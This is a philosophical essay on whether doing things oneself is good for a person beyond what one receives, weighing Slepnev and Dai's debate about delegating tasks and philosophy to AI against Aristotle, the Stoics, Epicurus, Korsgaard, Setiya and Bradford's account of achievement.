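Whether a receiver needs a brain depends on what they want to receive. Slepnev made an earlier version of the argument in the comments on his 2024 post *An argument that consequentialism is incomplete*. In that version, the endpoint was "a sort of amoeba" that needed no body to overcome obstacles and no brain to solve problems, because it only had to "receive and enjoy". But enjoyment requires some kind of mind, so an amoeba that feels nothing isn't getting what a hedonist wants.

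Bare pleasure may need little more than consciousness. Appreciation needs attention and memory, because a listener has to remember a theme to notice that it has come back. Knowledge needs understanding, and someone who can't follow a proof gains little from being given one. The more a receiver wants to appreciate and know, the larger the mind they have to keep. A receiver who wants to understand everything would end up as an enormous mind rather than a blob.

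The blob also poorly represents someone who wants certain things to be true of the world. A parent may want above all that their children thrive, including after the parent's death. The parent doesn't have to receive anything for this wish to come true. Taken to its limit, such a value leads to a world that is just as the person wanted but doesn't contain them. That may be unsettling too, but many parents would accept it.

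A defender of activity can point out that following a proof and noticing a theme are things a person does, but the receiver needs them only as a means to understanding. If a machine could put the finished understanding into the receiver's head, they would see no loss in skipping the work. So the wish for knowledge gives the receiver a reason to keep a mind, but not a reason to value its activity for its own sake.

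This leaves a more modest version of Slepnev's claim, that a pure receiver needs a mind that can take things in but may not need one that plans, chooses or solves problems. Such a receiver is close to his amoeba, and this version is harder to refute than the one about a brainless blob. The life it describes is also less repellent. Someone who spent their life listening to great music with full attention would miss a good deal, but most people would not call them a blob.

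### Blobs, polymaths and carvers

Leonardo and the blob differ in much more than activity. The blob has no friends or thoughts, and perhaps no pleasures, while Leonardo had all of these and left paintings that people still enjoy. An experientialist can therefore prefer Leonardo's life for its rich experience, and someone who holds the outcome view can prefer it for the paintings. Neither has to agree that the activity of painting was good for Leonardo in itself. Crisp's method of comparing two people who are alike in everything but the disputed good would remove these other differences, but the blob would then have to be as happy as Leonardo and leave as many masterpieces.

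Leonardo learned from a master, lived on patrons' money and presumably enjoyed things that other people had made, so he is not the endpoint of values that are only about doing, either. A person who valued only doing would get nothing they valued from a present or a friend's song, and would not mind if every bridge they built fell down. Slepnev grants in his 2024 post that both kinds of wish become strange at the extreme, and mentions the novelist Greg Egan's character who carves table legs for thousands of hours. It would be fairer to compare the blob with the carver, or Leonardo with someone who receives a great deal and leads a full life.

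Slepnev could answer that the carver is at least still somebody, since carving takes hands, attention and some idea of a good table leg. Values about doing always require someone to act, whereas values about receiving might be satisfied with very little of the person left. This difference survives the objections and is the best reason the argument gives for wanting some activity in one's life, though it does not make the carver's life a good one.

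Endpoints may also be an unfair test of values. A commenter on the 2024 post who defends judging wishes by their consequences admits that this fails when people take it too far, but adds that everything does. Thrift, for example, becomes miserliness when a person cares about nothing else. The blob may likewise be bad because it lacks other concerns. In that case the argument supports only the conclusion that a person should not value receiving alone, which anyone with a mixed view already accepts. It doesn't settle how much weight doing should have or which tasks, such as navigating, a person should keep.

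Another commenter had answered the amoeba version by saying that people value having a body that does things. This commenter separates wishes that one just wants fulfilled, such as an end to suffering, from wishes about one's own life, such as learning physics from the ground up or writing a book that an AI could have written. The commenter would gladly leave the suffering to an "amorphous blob", an AI, possibly one that feels nothing, that would run a utopia while people got on with whatever interested them. Slepnev thought these arguments were good and said they gave him a lot to think about. They show that someone can gladly receive peace and medicine without being on the way to receiving everything. But in making them, the commenter agrees with Slepnev that some activities are worth keeping for their own sake.

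### Receiving Leonardo's abilities

Dai's first reply in 2025 was that a person might want to receive what Slepnev admired. They could ask to be like Leonardo, or to do everything effortlessly and extremely well. Delegation might even help them achieve this sooner by freeing time for work in which they have a comparative advantage, meaning work that requires them to give up less of other things than it would require of other people. Dai also pointed out that by calling these activities "chores", Slepnev seemed to imply that he didn't enjoy them.

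This reply casts doubt on the opening premise. Abilities are powers of thought and action, and a person could want them for their own sake, as they might want to be tall. Nozick's transformation machine would supply them. But an ability has little point if nobody uses it. If the person wants to use it, they value an activity as well as something they are given, so they no longer want only to receive.

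Slepnev made a similar point about habit. He saw no use in asking an AI to make him good at things if he was the kind of person who would just keep asking it to do more for him, because that would lead back to the blob. The alternative is to like doing things, and in that case, he asked, "why not start now"? Leonardo didn't set out to become a polymath, but liked doing things and did them even when they were a bit difficult, which is all Slepnev meant by a chore.

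There can be good reasons not to start now. Someone who loves walking in the hills may still wait for a train to take them there. Dai gave a similar answer. He asks AI to do things only because doing them himself would take too much effort or cost too much. If AI could make him good at them for no more effort than having them done, he would do them himself. He was pretty sure, for instance, that he would love the experience of playing like a concert pianist.

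Dai concedes something here, because if playing music took the same time and effort as asking for it, only something about playing could lead him to play. He speaks of the *experience* of playing, so he may want only the feeling of it, and then an experientialist can explain his choice. Even so, music made by someone else would not satisfy him. In many cases, though, doing something oneself will always take more time or effort than delegating it. Even a perfect writer needs an afternoon to write a long letter that a machine can finish in seconds. Someone who delegates whenever it saves time or effort will delegate the letter however well they write, so Slepnev's worry about habit still applies to them.

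Slepnev thought that the pianist example involved a "type error", a programmer's term for using one kind of thing where another belongs. He thought that "having something to say" is what matters in a musician, and that fast fingers can't replace it. Likewise, he saw no point in being able to write like a professional without having things one wants to write.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants a machine to give them an artist's whole life, because if the machine supplied the ideas as well as the technique, the pianist would be performing the machine's ideas. But many amateurs with nothing new to say play Bach because they love it, and a composer with arthritis could make good use of fast fingers. The reply also fits badly with Slepnev's own list of things he wants to do himself. People who find their way across a city without a map aren't expressing anything. If that is worth doing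 for its own sake, having something to say can't be what makes activity valuable in general.

One can dispute Dai's point about saving time without mentioning final value. *Leaky Delegation* is a post by someone who once thought it irrational for people with valuable time not to delegate as much as they could. The writer now cooks every day and argues that hidden factors sometimes make one's own work better or cheaper than an expert's. But even if delegation saves as much time as Dai thinks, the person has to spend that time somehow. Someone who gives up cooking to compose has exchanged one activity for another, which is consistent with the activity view.

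### Lost skills and dependence on companies

Slepnev also made what he called a practical argument about the tools that companies were offering at the time. Handing over the task of understanding people did not seem like a step towards Leonardo to him, because he would stop using an important part of his mind. He added that the companies selling these tools would love to make him dependent on them and have some history of getting people addicted.

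Dai agreed that lost skills and exploitation are risks to keep in mind, but he has generally preferred shortcuts. He bought a satnav for his car as soon as they came out and gave up learning an instrument very early, and he has not regretted either choice. His lack of regret is weak evidence, since someone who gave up an instrument early knows little about what playing one well is like. Slepnev's habits are also weak evidence, because he says he enjoys finding his way from memory, so even a hedonist would advise him to continue.

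A pure receiver should share these practical worries, because it is unwise to depend completely on a supplier who may raise the price. The worries would disappear if an honest supplier offered a service that left every skill intact. Slepnev's claim about final value would remain, because he wants to do some things himself however good the machines are.

It is also uncertain how much thinking people lose by delegating some of it. *Outsourcing thinking* (2026), which accepts that unused abilities decline, discusses the writer Andy Masley's argument that there is no fixed amount of thinking to do, because thinking tends to produce more things to think about. A person who hands over part of it may therefore have as much left as before. This would reassure someone who cares about how much they think, but Slepnev wants to go on understanding people himself, and more time spent thinking about something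 else would not replace that.

### Philosophy as the test case

Slepnev then asked whether Dai would be willing to outsource philosophy, a subject on which Dai does have something to say. If there was any task Dai wanted to keep for himself, it should have been this one. In his 2023 post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes becoming interested in science at about ten, and then in the philosophy of science, probability theory and decision theory, as each subject raised questions about what lay behind it. By thirty-five he had reached metaphilosophy, which asks what philosophy is and how people can do it well.

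Dai answered that outsourcing philosophy, or finding a safe way to do it, is the main thing he has been trying to do for decades. When he heard of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), one of his first reactions was that he could finally get answers to his favourite philosophical problems. He then wondered how to make sure the answers were correct. He would also love to have more humans who could solve these problems. He thinks the best bet is to pause AI development and use genetic enhancement to raise human intelligence. The enhanced humans could solve metaphilosophy and the other problems of AI safety, then either leave the rest of philosophy to a superintelligence or decide what else to do.

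Slepnev had not expected this, and neither had most of the AI models that Dai asked to predict his reply. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 got it right on the first try, and it was wrong on the second. GPT-5 predicted that he would refuse because he didn't trust current AI enough, confusing his worry about safety with a wish to keep the work. The test shows how natural it is to assume that a person who has spent decades on something must want to go on doing it, though it is little evidence of what AI can do now, because models have improved a great deal since then.

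Dai may get more from doing philosophy than his answer suggests. He has said that he writes about AI's long-term problems partly out of intellectual curiosity and partly for recognition from a small group, and he finds these problems more interesting than many other puzzles. Still, curiosity is a wish to know something, and someone else's answer can satisfy it.

Dai's willingness to outsource philosophy doesn't prove that he places no final value on doing it, because he thinks so much is at stake. He warns in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably cause waste on an astronomical scale. If he is right, a person who insisted on working out the answers alone would be like a doctor who turned down a cure in order to discover it personally. Even someone who greatly valued doing philosophy could give it up for other people's sake.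 Dai's earlier remark that he can't think of any chore he intrinsically wants to keep is better evidence that he doesn't value the activity for itself. A better test still would be to offer him the solution to a favourite problem with no practical consequences and see whether he wanted to try it himself first.

People may also need to do some philosophy themselves to receive it from an AI. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog considers it reasonably likely, though not guaranteed, that AI can do good philosophy, and thinks the main difficulty is that people generally can't verify the answers. Someone who wants to check an answer may have to work through the reasoning. In the comments on Dai's 2023 post, one reader suggests that there may be no single right way to do philosophy. Another replies that people might then need to decide which approaches they endorse before delegating to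 anything smarter than themselves. If so, they would have to do this part themselves, because there would be no correct answer for an AI to find. In June 2026, Dai was still discussing whether AI can be trusted with such questions, in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Fin Moorhouse. But these are all reasons why someone who wants good answers might have to do some philosophy, and a person could accept them and still consider the work a nuisance.

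### Different people, different endpoints

Slepnev explained Dai's answer with an idea the two had discussed long before, that a person's true values may depend partly on how that person would choose to extrapolate them through further thought and experience. If so, two people could start with similar values and end up with very different ones, because each judges the next change by values that earlier changes have altered.

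Two friends might both enjoy puzzles, one slightly more for the solving and the other slightly more for the solutions. Someone offers them a device that gives the answer to any puzzle. One declines it, gets better at solving puzzles, comes to care about solving them even more, and is glad of the change. The other accepts, learns many answers, comes to see working things out as a delay, and is also glad. Neither has necessarily made a mistake. Slepnev suspected that he was only "slightly more attached" than Dai to some aspects of human experience, and that this made a large difference to where each of them would end up.

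If he is right, the blob argument applies to fewer people than it first seems to. It depends on the judgement that Leonardo is the better endpoint, which Slepnev introduced with the words "to me". People who share that judgement can use the argument to discover that they value doing things themselves. Dai has little reason to see himself in the blob, since what he looks forward to receiving would leave him understanding problems that have puzzled him for most of his life. He had asked whether people who don't mind outsourcing all their chores are wrong. Slepnev never said they are, and his explanation suggests they need not be.

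The idea also makes endpoints a worse test of people's current values. If a slight difference in attachment can determine whether someone becomes a Leonardo or a blob, the two may have started as very similar people with similarly reasonable values. Disgust at the blob is then weak evidence that anything was wrong with its original values.

If there were a correct way to reflect on values, people's values might diverge less, since one of the two friends could have reflected incorrectly without noticing. But even a permanent disagreement would be about what people value, not about what is good for them. Someone could develop their values carefully, settle on a life of receiving, and be worse off for it. To show that this would be true of Dai, a defender of activity needs an account of what is good for human beings that does not depend on what Dai wants.

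## Aristotle and the view that living well is activity

Aristotle gives an account of this kind in *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, and most later versions of the activity view owe something to it. He asks about *eudaimonia*, which is usually translated as "happiness". He means living well over a whole life rather than feeling cheerful, so the word is close to "well-being". He says that nearly everyone agrees happiness is the highest good people can achieve, but that they disagree about what it is.

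Aristotle rejects honour as a candidate for the highest good because it depends more on the people who give it than on the person who receives it. He thinks a person's good should be their own and hard to take away.

### The function argument

Aristotle's own answer starts from the idea that anything with a function, such as a flute-player or a sculptor, does well by performing it well. Carpenters and tanners have functions, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so he thinks it would be odd if a human being had none. He looks for a function peculiar to humans, which rules out feeding and growing, because plants do these too, and perceiving, because horses and oxen do. That leaves an active life of the part of the soul that has reason. Just as a good lyre-player plays the lyre well, a good human being lives this life well. The human good is therefore activity of the soul "in accordance with virtue",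 over a complete life. Virtue here means excellence, which includes being good at understanding things as well as courage and generosity.

The step from trades to human beings is weak. A carpenter has a function because people want tables, and a foot has one because the body needs to walk, but nobody made human beings to serve a purpose. An activity can also be peculiar to humans, as forging banknotes is, without being good for them. Aristotle himself believed that gods think, so by his own account thinking is not peculiar to humans. And reasoning would be no less good for people if astronomers found other creatures that reason.

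A defender can drop the claim about peculiarity and say that any creature does well by developing and using its main powers, whether or not other creatures share them. Kraut held a view like this before he became an experientialist. But a deeper difficulty remains, because being a good example of a kind may not be good *for* the thing itself. Sharpness makes a knife good without benefiting it. A brave soldier who dies at twenty may be an excellent human being whose life went badly.

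Aristotle considers such deaths in Book IX of the same work and maintains his view. He says that a good person would choose a year of noble life over many humdrum years, and that people who die for others win a great prize for themselves. Many readers will admire the soldier but still think he lost more than he gained.

Theunissen puts less weight on the species, because she thinks a person's worthwhile ends must also suit their own aptitudes, loves and background. Finding the way without a map could then be good for Slepnev and pointless for Dai. Her view is easier to believe than the function argument, but it can't show that Dai is missing something merely because he is human. A critic would have to show that some activity Dai has given up would have suited him.

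### Having an ability and using it

Aristotle has another argument for activity, which doesn't depend on function. Some people identify happiness with virtue, but a person could have virtue while asleep or while doing nothing their whole life. Nobody would call that person happy, he says, "unless he were maintaining a thesis at all costs". He later compares life to the Olympic Games, where the crown goes to people who compete, and not to the strongest and most beautiful people in the crowd. In the same way, the good things in life go to people who act.

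Aristotle's example of the crown is a better illustration of his view than an argument for it. Prizes exist to reward competing, but plenty of good things, such as health, come to people who have done nothing to win them. His example of the sleeper is a more serious argument. Someone who was given Leonardo's abilities, as Dai imagined, and never used them would be like the strong man in the crowd who doesn't compete.

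Kraut thinks the sleeper's trouble is a lack of experience. People who are asleep have little conscious life apart from dreams, so an experientialist can agree that sleeping through one's life would be dreadful. But Aristotle mentions lifelong inactivity as well as sleep, and people can be inactive while awake. Someone wise and generous could be awake and content yet never do anything wise or generous. That seems a waste, and an experientialist can't explain it by a lack of consciousness. They could say that an active life would have felt richer, or that the waste is a loss to the people who went without help. Neither reply is foolish, so the example supports the activity view but doesn't prove it.

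### Handiwork and pleasure

In Book IX, Aristotle asks why people who do someone a good turn seem to love that person more than the person loves them. He rejects the usual explanation of his day, that benefactors are like lenders who want their debtors to stay alive and pay. Lenders have no affection for their debtors, he argues, whereas benefactors love people who will never be of any use to them. He compares benefactors to craftsmen, and to poets who dote on their poems as if they were children. He explains that everyone loves existing, and "we exist by virtue of activity", that is, by living and acting. A thing someone has made is in a sense its maker in action, so people love their work because they love their own existence.

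This gives one answer to a question Nozick left open, which is why people want to do things and not merely experience doing them. If a person's existence consists largely in what they do, then someone who only receives exists less fully. Poets' love of their own poems is weak evidence for such a large claim. People also dote on what they did not make, such as an adopted child or a football team. And a poet's love for a bad poem shows what the poet cares about, which may have little to do with what is good for the poet.

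Aristotle says it may be nobler to cause a friend to act than to act oneself, so he did not think a good person should do everything personally. For example, a captain who lets a younger player take the winning penalty gives up an action and does something fine. Ordinary delegation is different because people usually hand over a task to be rid of it, and the delegate may not want it either.

In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle also says that pleasure completes an activity, as an end that comes on top of it, like the bloom on people in their prime. The most pleasant activity is that of a sense or mind in good condition, engaged with the finest of its objects. A trained ear listening to beautiful music would be an example.

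If Aristotle is right, the pleasure of an activity belongs to that activity and is not a separate product of it. The pleasure of following a fugue, for example, differs from the pleasure of a drug that made someone equally cheerful. A hedonist could accept this and still say that people should follow fugues only because it is pleasant. Aristotle asks whether people choose life for the sake of pleasure or pleasure for the sake of life, but he sets the question aside because the two seem inseparable, so he does not settle the dispute with hedonists.

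### Seeing and building

In *Metaphysics*, Book IX, Aristotle distinguishes activities that have an end point from those that do not. A person who is seeing something has already seen it, and a person who understands something has already understood it, but a person who is slimming is not yet slim. Living well is like seeing, because at any moment a person who is living well has also lived well. Aristotle makes the same point in the *Ethics* with the example of building a temple. Fitting the stones together and fluting the columns are different jobs, each incomplete, and the building is complete only when the temple stands.

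Scholars disagree about whether the passage belongs where it appears in the *Metaphysics*. Burnyeat (2022), in *Kinēsis vs. energeia*, describes it as "in (but not of)" the book, meaning that Aristotle wrote it but not for that place. *Being as Activity* argues that it does belong there because the rest of the argument needs it. The dispute has little effect on the ethics, since the temple example makes a similar distinction.

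The distinction matters a good deal for delegation. Aristotle explains a little later that when an activity has a product, the activity is in the thing being made, so building takes place in the house. When it has no product, the activity is in the person, as seeing is in the one who sees. He puts well-being in this second group because it is a kind of life. Someone else can therefore build a person's house but cannot see a view for them.

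So Aristotle did not much mind the idea of handing over production. He says at the start of the *Ethics* that where an activity has a separate product, the product is by nature better than the activity. In the *Politics* he imagines shuttles that weave by themselves, and remarks that master craftsmen would then need no assistants and masters no slaves. He doesn't suggest that anyone would miss the weaving. Someone who loves weaving has reason to object, and so do the poets in Book IX of the *Ethics*, who seem to love having written their poems as well as the poems themselves.

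Kieran Setiya uses a similar distinction in *Midlife* (2017), where he calls activities with an end point "telic" and those without one "atelic", from the Greek *telos*, "end". Walking home is telic because it is over when the walker arrives, while going for a walk is atelic because the walker can stop but never finishes. Setiya became interested in this in his mid-thirties, when he had a successful academic career but saw his future as a series of achievements to get through. He argues that success ends a project, so someone whose life gets its meaning from a project is working to remove that project from their life. He recommends putting more value on atelic activities, such as thinking about philosophy or spending time with one's children, which are fully present while they last.

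Setiya's example of the walker departs from Aristotle, who treats walking as a movement defined by where it starts and finishes. But Setiya is surely right that people can do the same thing both as a project with an endpoint and as an activity without one. A climber may be trying to reach the summit and also enjoying a day of climbing, and a lift would help her reach the summit but end the climbing. The distinction does not show that atelic activities are better for people. Watching television is atelic, and many people are glad to have finished a book or raised a child to adulthood.

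### The archer and the target

Many good activities are partly like seeing and partly like building. Someone who helps a friend out of debt wants the friend to be free of debt, and the help may fail through nobody's fault. Interpreters of Aristotle disagree about whether a failed attempt counts as living well. Jennifer Whiting, for example, thinks Aristotle counts the benefit to the friend as part of the virtuous action, so the helper can't fully control whether they have performed it.

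The Stoics, a school founded in Athens around 300 BC, gave a stricter answer. In Cicero's *De Finibus* (trans. H. Rackham, 1931), the Roman statesman Cato explains it with the example of an archer. The archer's "ultimate end" is to do everything possible to aim straight. Hitting the target is "to be chosen" but not "to be desired". The target stands for things such as health, wealth and freedom from pain. The Stoics called these "preferred" and thought it sensible to pursue them, but denied that they were goods or made anyone happier. They believed that only virtue does that, and that virtue depends entirely on the person, just as the archer's aim does even when a gust of wind spoils the shot.

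An obvious objection to the Stoic view is that archers care about aiming because they want to hit things. Klein (2014), in *Of Archery and Virtue*, traces one version of this objection to Carneades, the head of Plato's Academy in the second century BC. Carneades argued that no skill is concerned with itself. Medicine is concerned with health, and navigation with steering a ship. If wisdom is the skill of living, it too needs something outside itself to aim at. The Stoics must then either admit that results are part of happiness, as Aristotle did, or accept that a rational person has two separate ultimate ends. Plutarch later complained that, on the Stoic view, an archer does everything possible in order to have done everything possible, rather than to hit the target.

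Klein thinks most scholars have misread the archer. On his reading, Cicero describes an unusual archer, one who wants only to aim well, to contrast the Stoic position with ordinary archery. The Stoics preferred comparisons with dancing and acting, in which the performance is itself the end, and with ball games. Epictetus, a Stoic teacher of the first and second centuries AD, compared Socrates on trial to a man playing ball with prison, exile and poison. The player takes great care over catching the ball but is indifferent to the ball itself.

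Games show that people can aim seriously at something whose attainment has no value of its own, so the Stoic position is at least coherent. It is much less attractive when the outcome matters. Klein accepts that, for a Stoic, a doctor who desires to cure a patient has mistaken something indifferent for a good. Yet few patients would want a doctor who regarded their recovery as indifferent. In the fourth book of *De Finibus*, Cicero raises the broader worry that if honourable conduct is the only good, we have no reason to look after our health or property, or to take part in government. He thinks that when the Stoics call such things "preferred", they are readmitting the ordinary goods under another name.

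A defender of activity can avoid most of this by separating the doctor's good from the patient's. The patient's survival matters enormously for the patient's sake, and the doctor is right to desire it. How well the doctor's own life goes may still depend mainly on practising medicine with skill and care. On this view, the doctor aims at something that matters, so Plutarch's complaint doesn't apply.

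### Epicurus on the art of living

Epicurus, who founded his school in Athens at about the same time as the first Stoics, held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. He thought this needed no argument. According to Cicero's *On Ends* (*De Finibus*), he said that we judge pleasure by the senses, so it is enough to remind people of the facts. Cicero was hostile to Epicureanism and took this as a sign that Epicureans could not argue well. But the claim is reasonable about pain, since someone with a burnt hand does not need a theory of human function to know that something bad is happening to them.

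Torquatus, who speaks for Epicurus earlier in Cicero's dialogue, uses the same examples as Carneades. He says that people value medicine for health and navigation for safe voyages, and that they likewise want wisdom, the art of living, only for the pleasure it produces. Cato takes the opposite view and compares wisdom to dancing. Their disagreement resembles the one between Dai, who wants philosophy done, and Slepnev, who wants to do things.

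Each school also appealed to the behaviour of infants. The Epicureans said that newborn creatures seek pleasure before anything can have corrupted them. The Stoics replied that infants seek what keeps them healthy before they have felt pleasure or pain. Cicero's Cato adds that children enjoy working something out for themselves "even though they gain nothing by it". This is a good observation, but an Epicurean would expect it too, since Cato says that the children *enjoy* the activity.

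Epicurus thought the highest pleasure was freedom from pain and anxiety, and that the way to reach it was to live simply, with friends, and to study philosophy until one stopped fearing the gods and death. His followers were therefore fairly active. But if a pill removed the fear of death as thoroughly and safely as philosophy does, an Epicurean would have no reason to prefer philosophy, except for any pleasure in it. Aristotle would still have a reason, because he thought understanding was part of living well.

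Epicurus's examples show persuasively that pleasure is good and pain bad without further justification, but they don't show that nothing else is good. The senses can't settle that question, since a person can't taste or feel that there are no other goods.

### Persons as agents

Unlike Aristotle, Christine Korsgaard starts her argument from what it is to make a decision. She is responding to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit argued that a person's continued existence consists only of a body and a series of connected physical and mental events, with no separate self that has them. He thought this made it more plausible, in ethics, to pay less attention to persons and more to experiences themselves.

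Korsgaard replied to Parfit in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) that persons are agents as well as subjects of experience, and that his picture leaves out their agency. Even if there is no deep metaphysical self, a person has one body and has to decide what to do with it. Someone who wants both to stay and to leave can't do both, so they have to settle the matter in a way that counts as their own decision. Most things worth doing also take time. To train as a nurse or bring up a child, a person has to treat whoever will be there next year as the same person who is making the plan now. Korsgaard concludes that people are unified over time because they have a life to lead, not the other way round.

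Korsgaard also thinks it matters how a person comes to change. While Parfit counts how many memories, beliefs and desires carry over from one time to another, she gives special weight to changes that people bring about themselves. Someone who abandons a religion after years of thought has changed a great deal, but they are the author of the change. They would not be its author if a surgeon had altered their brain with the same result.

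If Korsgaard is right, nobody deciding how to live can think of themselves only as a place where experiences occur, even if they decide to spend the rest of their life receiving. This is a problem for anyone who pictures a life as a container to be filled with good feelings. But it does not show that exercising agency is good for a person. A hedonist can agree that people must choose, and advise them to choose whatever is most pleasant. A person can also freely decide, once, to leave most later decisions to others. Korsgaard describes what people are, and a defender of the activity view must also show that it is good for them to live in accordance with what they are. Aristotle tried to show this with his function argument.

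### Being loved, resting and people who can do little

If well-being consisted only in activity, nothing that merely happens to a person could be good for them. Being loved is a hard case for that view. Aristotle says that loving is like doing something, while being loved is like "having something done to you", and he ranks loving higher. Most of his reasons why a happy person needs friends concern activity. Friends are people to do good to, their good actions are a pleasure to watch, and it is easier to stay active in company. He advises people to go at once to friends in trouble but to be slow to accept kindnesses, though not so slow that they get a reputation as kill-joys.

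Aristotle's view leaves out the good of being loved, which many people would name first. A woman with advanced dementia may no longer be able to do much for her daughter, but her daughter's love still seems to be one of the best things in her life. Aristotle might answer that the mother enjoys her daughter's visits, and that enjoying someone's company is an activity. Perhaps so, but the love itself is something she receives from her daughter. Someone who holds a mixed view can simply say that being loved is good for the mother.

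Rest is easier to reconcile with the view that living well is activity. Aristotle points out that no human being can be active without a break, which is why nobody is pleased all the time, and he thinks people relax in order to be active again. That is true of sleep before an exam, but it is a poor account of an afternoon in a hammock, which most people don't treat as preparation for work.

The most serious objection concerns people who can do little. Aristotle says that happiness is open to everyone who is not "maimed" in their capacity for virtue, and he denies that animals or children can be happy. People who call a boy happy, he says, are congratulating him on his prospects. Some of this is less harsh than it sounds, because by happiness he means a whole life gone well, which a child has not yet had. But soothing a baby's colic is plainly good for the baby, who is not yet capable of rational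 activity, so such activity cannot be the whole of a person's good.

Disability doesn't refute the claim that activity is part of living well for those capable of it. Physical disability in particular need not take away much of a person's activity. Aristotle recognises that people act through friends and money as well as through their own bodies, and says elsewhere that people in a sense do themselves what they do through friends, because the action starts with them. A paralysed architect who directs a team of draughtsmen is designing a building. For people with severe intellectual disabilities, Theunissen's idea that ends should fit the person is more helpful than the idea of a single human function. Choosing which song to hear next may be a real exercise of someone's powers, and a carer who always chooses for them to save time may be taking away something they value.

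### What is left to receive

Aristotle counts a great deal as activity. The musician is "active with his hearing", and so is a member of the audience. He treats every sense as active in relation to its object, and he says that human life is essentially perceiving or thinking. On that usage, someone sunbathing is active too. This makes the activity view easy to accept, but the view then rules out very little, since even a hedonist's most passive pleasures would count as activity.

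Ordinary cases suggest a narrower line. Kraut says that people want a sensation from chocolate cake, and that chewing and swallowing add nothing to it. Theunissen usually insists that pleasure is not the purpose of an activity, but makes an exception for strawberry sorbet. Tasting sorbet requires little of a person beyond a working tongue. Following a quartet requires much more, and people can do it well or badly. It seems better to treat the difference between receiving and doing as one of degree, according to how much of what happens depends on the person's own powers. On this view, people mostly receive warmth, sweetness and relief from pain, while listening and reading are mostly activity, even though the music and the book come from someone else.

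An active life also depends on things a person receives, including other people's products. Aristotle says that it is hard or impossible to do fine things without the proper equipment. A reader needs a book, and a doctor needs drugs that somebody else discovered. His argument does not require them to make these things themselves.

Aristotle would even have had some sympathy with Dai. He ranked contemplation above every other activity, and expected people who know the truth to spend their time more pleasantly than people still looking for it. If a machine gave Dai the answers to his favourite problems and he spent his days understanding them, he would be close to Aristotle's ideal. Aristotle would have been more troubled by someone who let a machine decide when to be generous and to whom, because he thought making such choices well was a large part of being a good person.

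## Achievement, games and practices

Medicine fits Aristotle's remark that a product is better than the activity that makes it. People study diseases to cure them, and a cure works equally well whoever discovered it. If a person's own activity has final value, finding a cure should be good for the finder in some way that having the cure is not.

### One cure and two discoverers

A hypothetical researcher has spent twenty years looking for a cure for a fatal childhood disease. In one version of the case she finds it, and in another a stranger finds the same cure on the same day and she reads about it. The same children recover on the same days in both versions. She has all the money she needs and no interest in prizes.

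On the outcome view, the two versions are equally good as far as the children's recovery goes. The researcher works just as hard in both, so any difference between them concerns the value of succeeding. To test whether activity itself has value, we can add a third version in which she spends the twenty years on a beach, just as pleasantly, and the stranger finds the cure. Someone who thinks the laboratory years were better for her, even though the stranger made her work unnecessary, believes that activity has final value.

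In *The Value of Achievements*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford (2012) argues that an achievement's value can't come only from what it produces. Her main evidence is achievements whose products are worth nothing. Being on top of Everest has no value in itself, yet the first ascent was a great achievement. The value of the product therefore can't explain the value of every achievement. But curing a disease might be a great achievement for a different reason, that the cure is a great good, so the Everest example doesn't yet show that the researcher gains anything by finding the cure. Bradford needs something that climbing and curing share, and she proposes difficulty.

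### Bradford on difficulty and competence

Bradford developed the full account in a book, *Achievement* (2015), and summarised it in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), a post on a philosophy blog. An achievement is a process that ends in a product and is difficult for the person doing it. Tying shoelaces isn't normally an achievement, but it is for Jim, who has only one arm. The person must also cause the product competently, which roughly means knowing what they are doing. In *Failure*, a later paper, Bradford imagines a novice golfer called Charlie who swings while facing the wrong way. A bird catches the ball and drops it in the hole, but Charlie has not achieved a hole-in-one. Bradford still allows for luck, since the development of penicillin was an achievement that involved plenty of it.

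To explain why achievement is good, Bradford turns to perfectionism, the theory that people do well by exercising characteristically human capacities. Aristotle focused on reason, and Bradford adds the will, which includes the capacity to make an effort. Difficult work exercises the will, and competent work exercises reason. Bradford thinks that exercising both in a single process is worth more than the two would be worth separately. The researcher is a good example, because she had to keep going after failed trials and work out each time what went wrong.

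Bradford still has to explain why exercising a human capacity is good for the person who has it, which is also a problem for Aristotle's function argument. This is less obvious for the will than for reason. Keeping up a feud for forty years takes great effort and some cunning, but few people would think it improved anyone's life. Bradford could reply that the harm of the feud outweighs the value of the effort, but a critic may doubt that the effort had any value.

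In 2015 Bradford held that people who miss their goal can still have an achievement, as long as their efforts were difficult and competent. On this view, the researcher would have achieved as much, in the respects Bradford considered essential, if the stranger found the cure first as if she found it herself. But it is hard to believe that twenty years spent looking for a cure are no better if they end in finding it.

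In *Failure*, Bradford revises her account. She now argues that the purpose of practical reason is to attain ends, and that attaining one adds value beyond that of the reasoning and effort. So finding the cure is better for the researcher than losing the race to it. If she loses, whether she has also suffered the evil of failure depends on her exact aim. Bradford describes a first-time marathon runner who aims to run the whole course rather than stop to walk. He fails if he walks, but he neither succeeds nor fails if a tornado makes the officials cancel the race. Similarly, a researcher who aimed to beat her rivals has failed when the stranger's news arrives, but if she aimed to find a cure rather than give up, the news is more like the tornado.

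### Needless difficulty and effortless genius

If difficulty adds value, it seems that the researcher could improve her life by working with one hand tied behind her back. Bradford discusses the similar case of someone who washes all their clothes in a basin with a washboard. She replies that people often choose the hard way in their spare time, for example when they bake bread or brew beer although they could easily buy better. She adds that difficulty is only one good among others, and that other people's needs or a more valuable achievement usually give us stronger reasons to do something else. Her second reply is better than her first, because people who bake their own bread may do it for the smell and the company, and they don't make the kneading harder on purpose.

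Dunkle (2019) presses the objection in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* with the example of a writer who injects capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, before starting an essay. Bradford can say that pain usually makes people less competent. But if this writer works just as well in pain, her account implies that the essay is a more valuable achievement. Dunkle therefore measures difficulty by the effort that an average competitor would need to do the same thing. The capsaicin then adds nothing to the essay's value as an achievement, because other writers manage without it. But most people tie their shoelaces easily, so Dunkle would have to compare Jim only with other people who have one arm to give him any credit for tying his.

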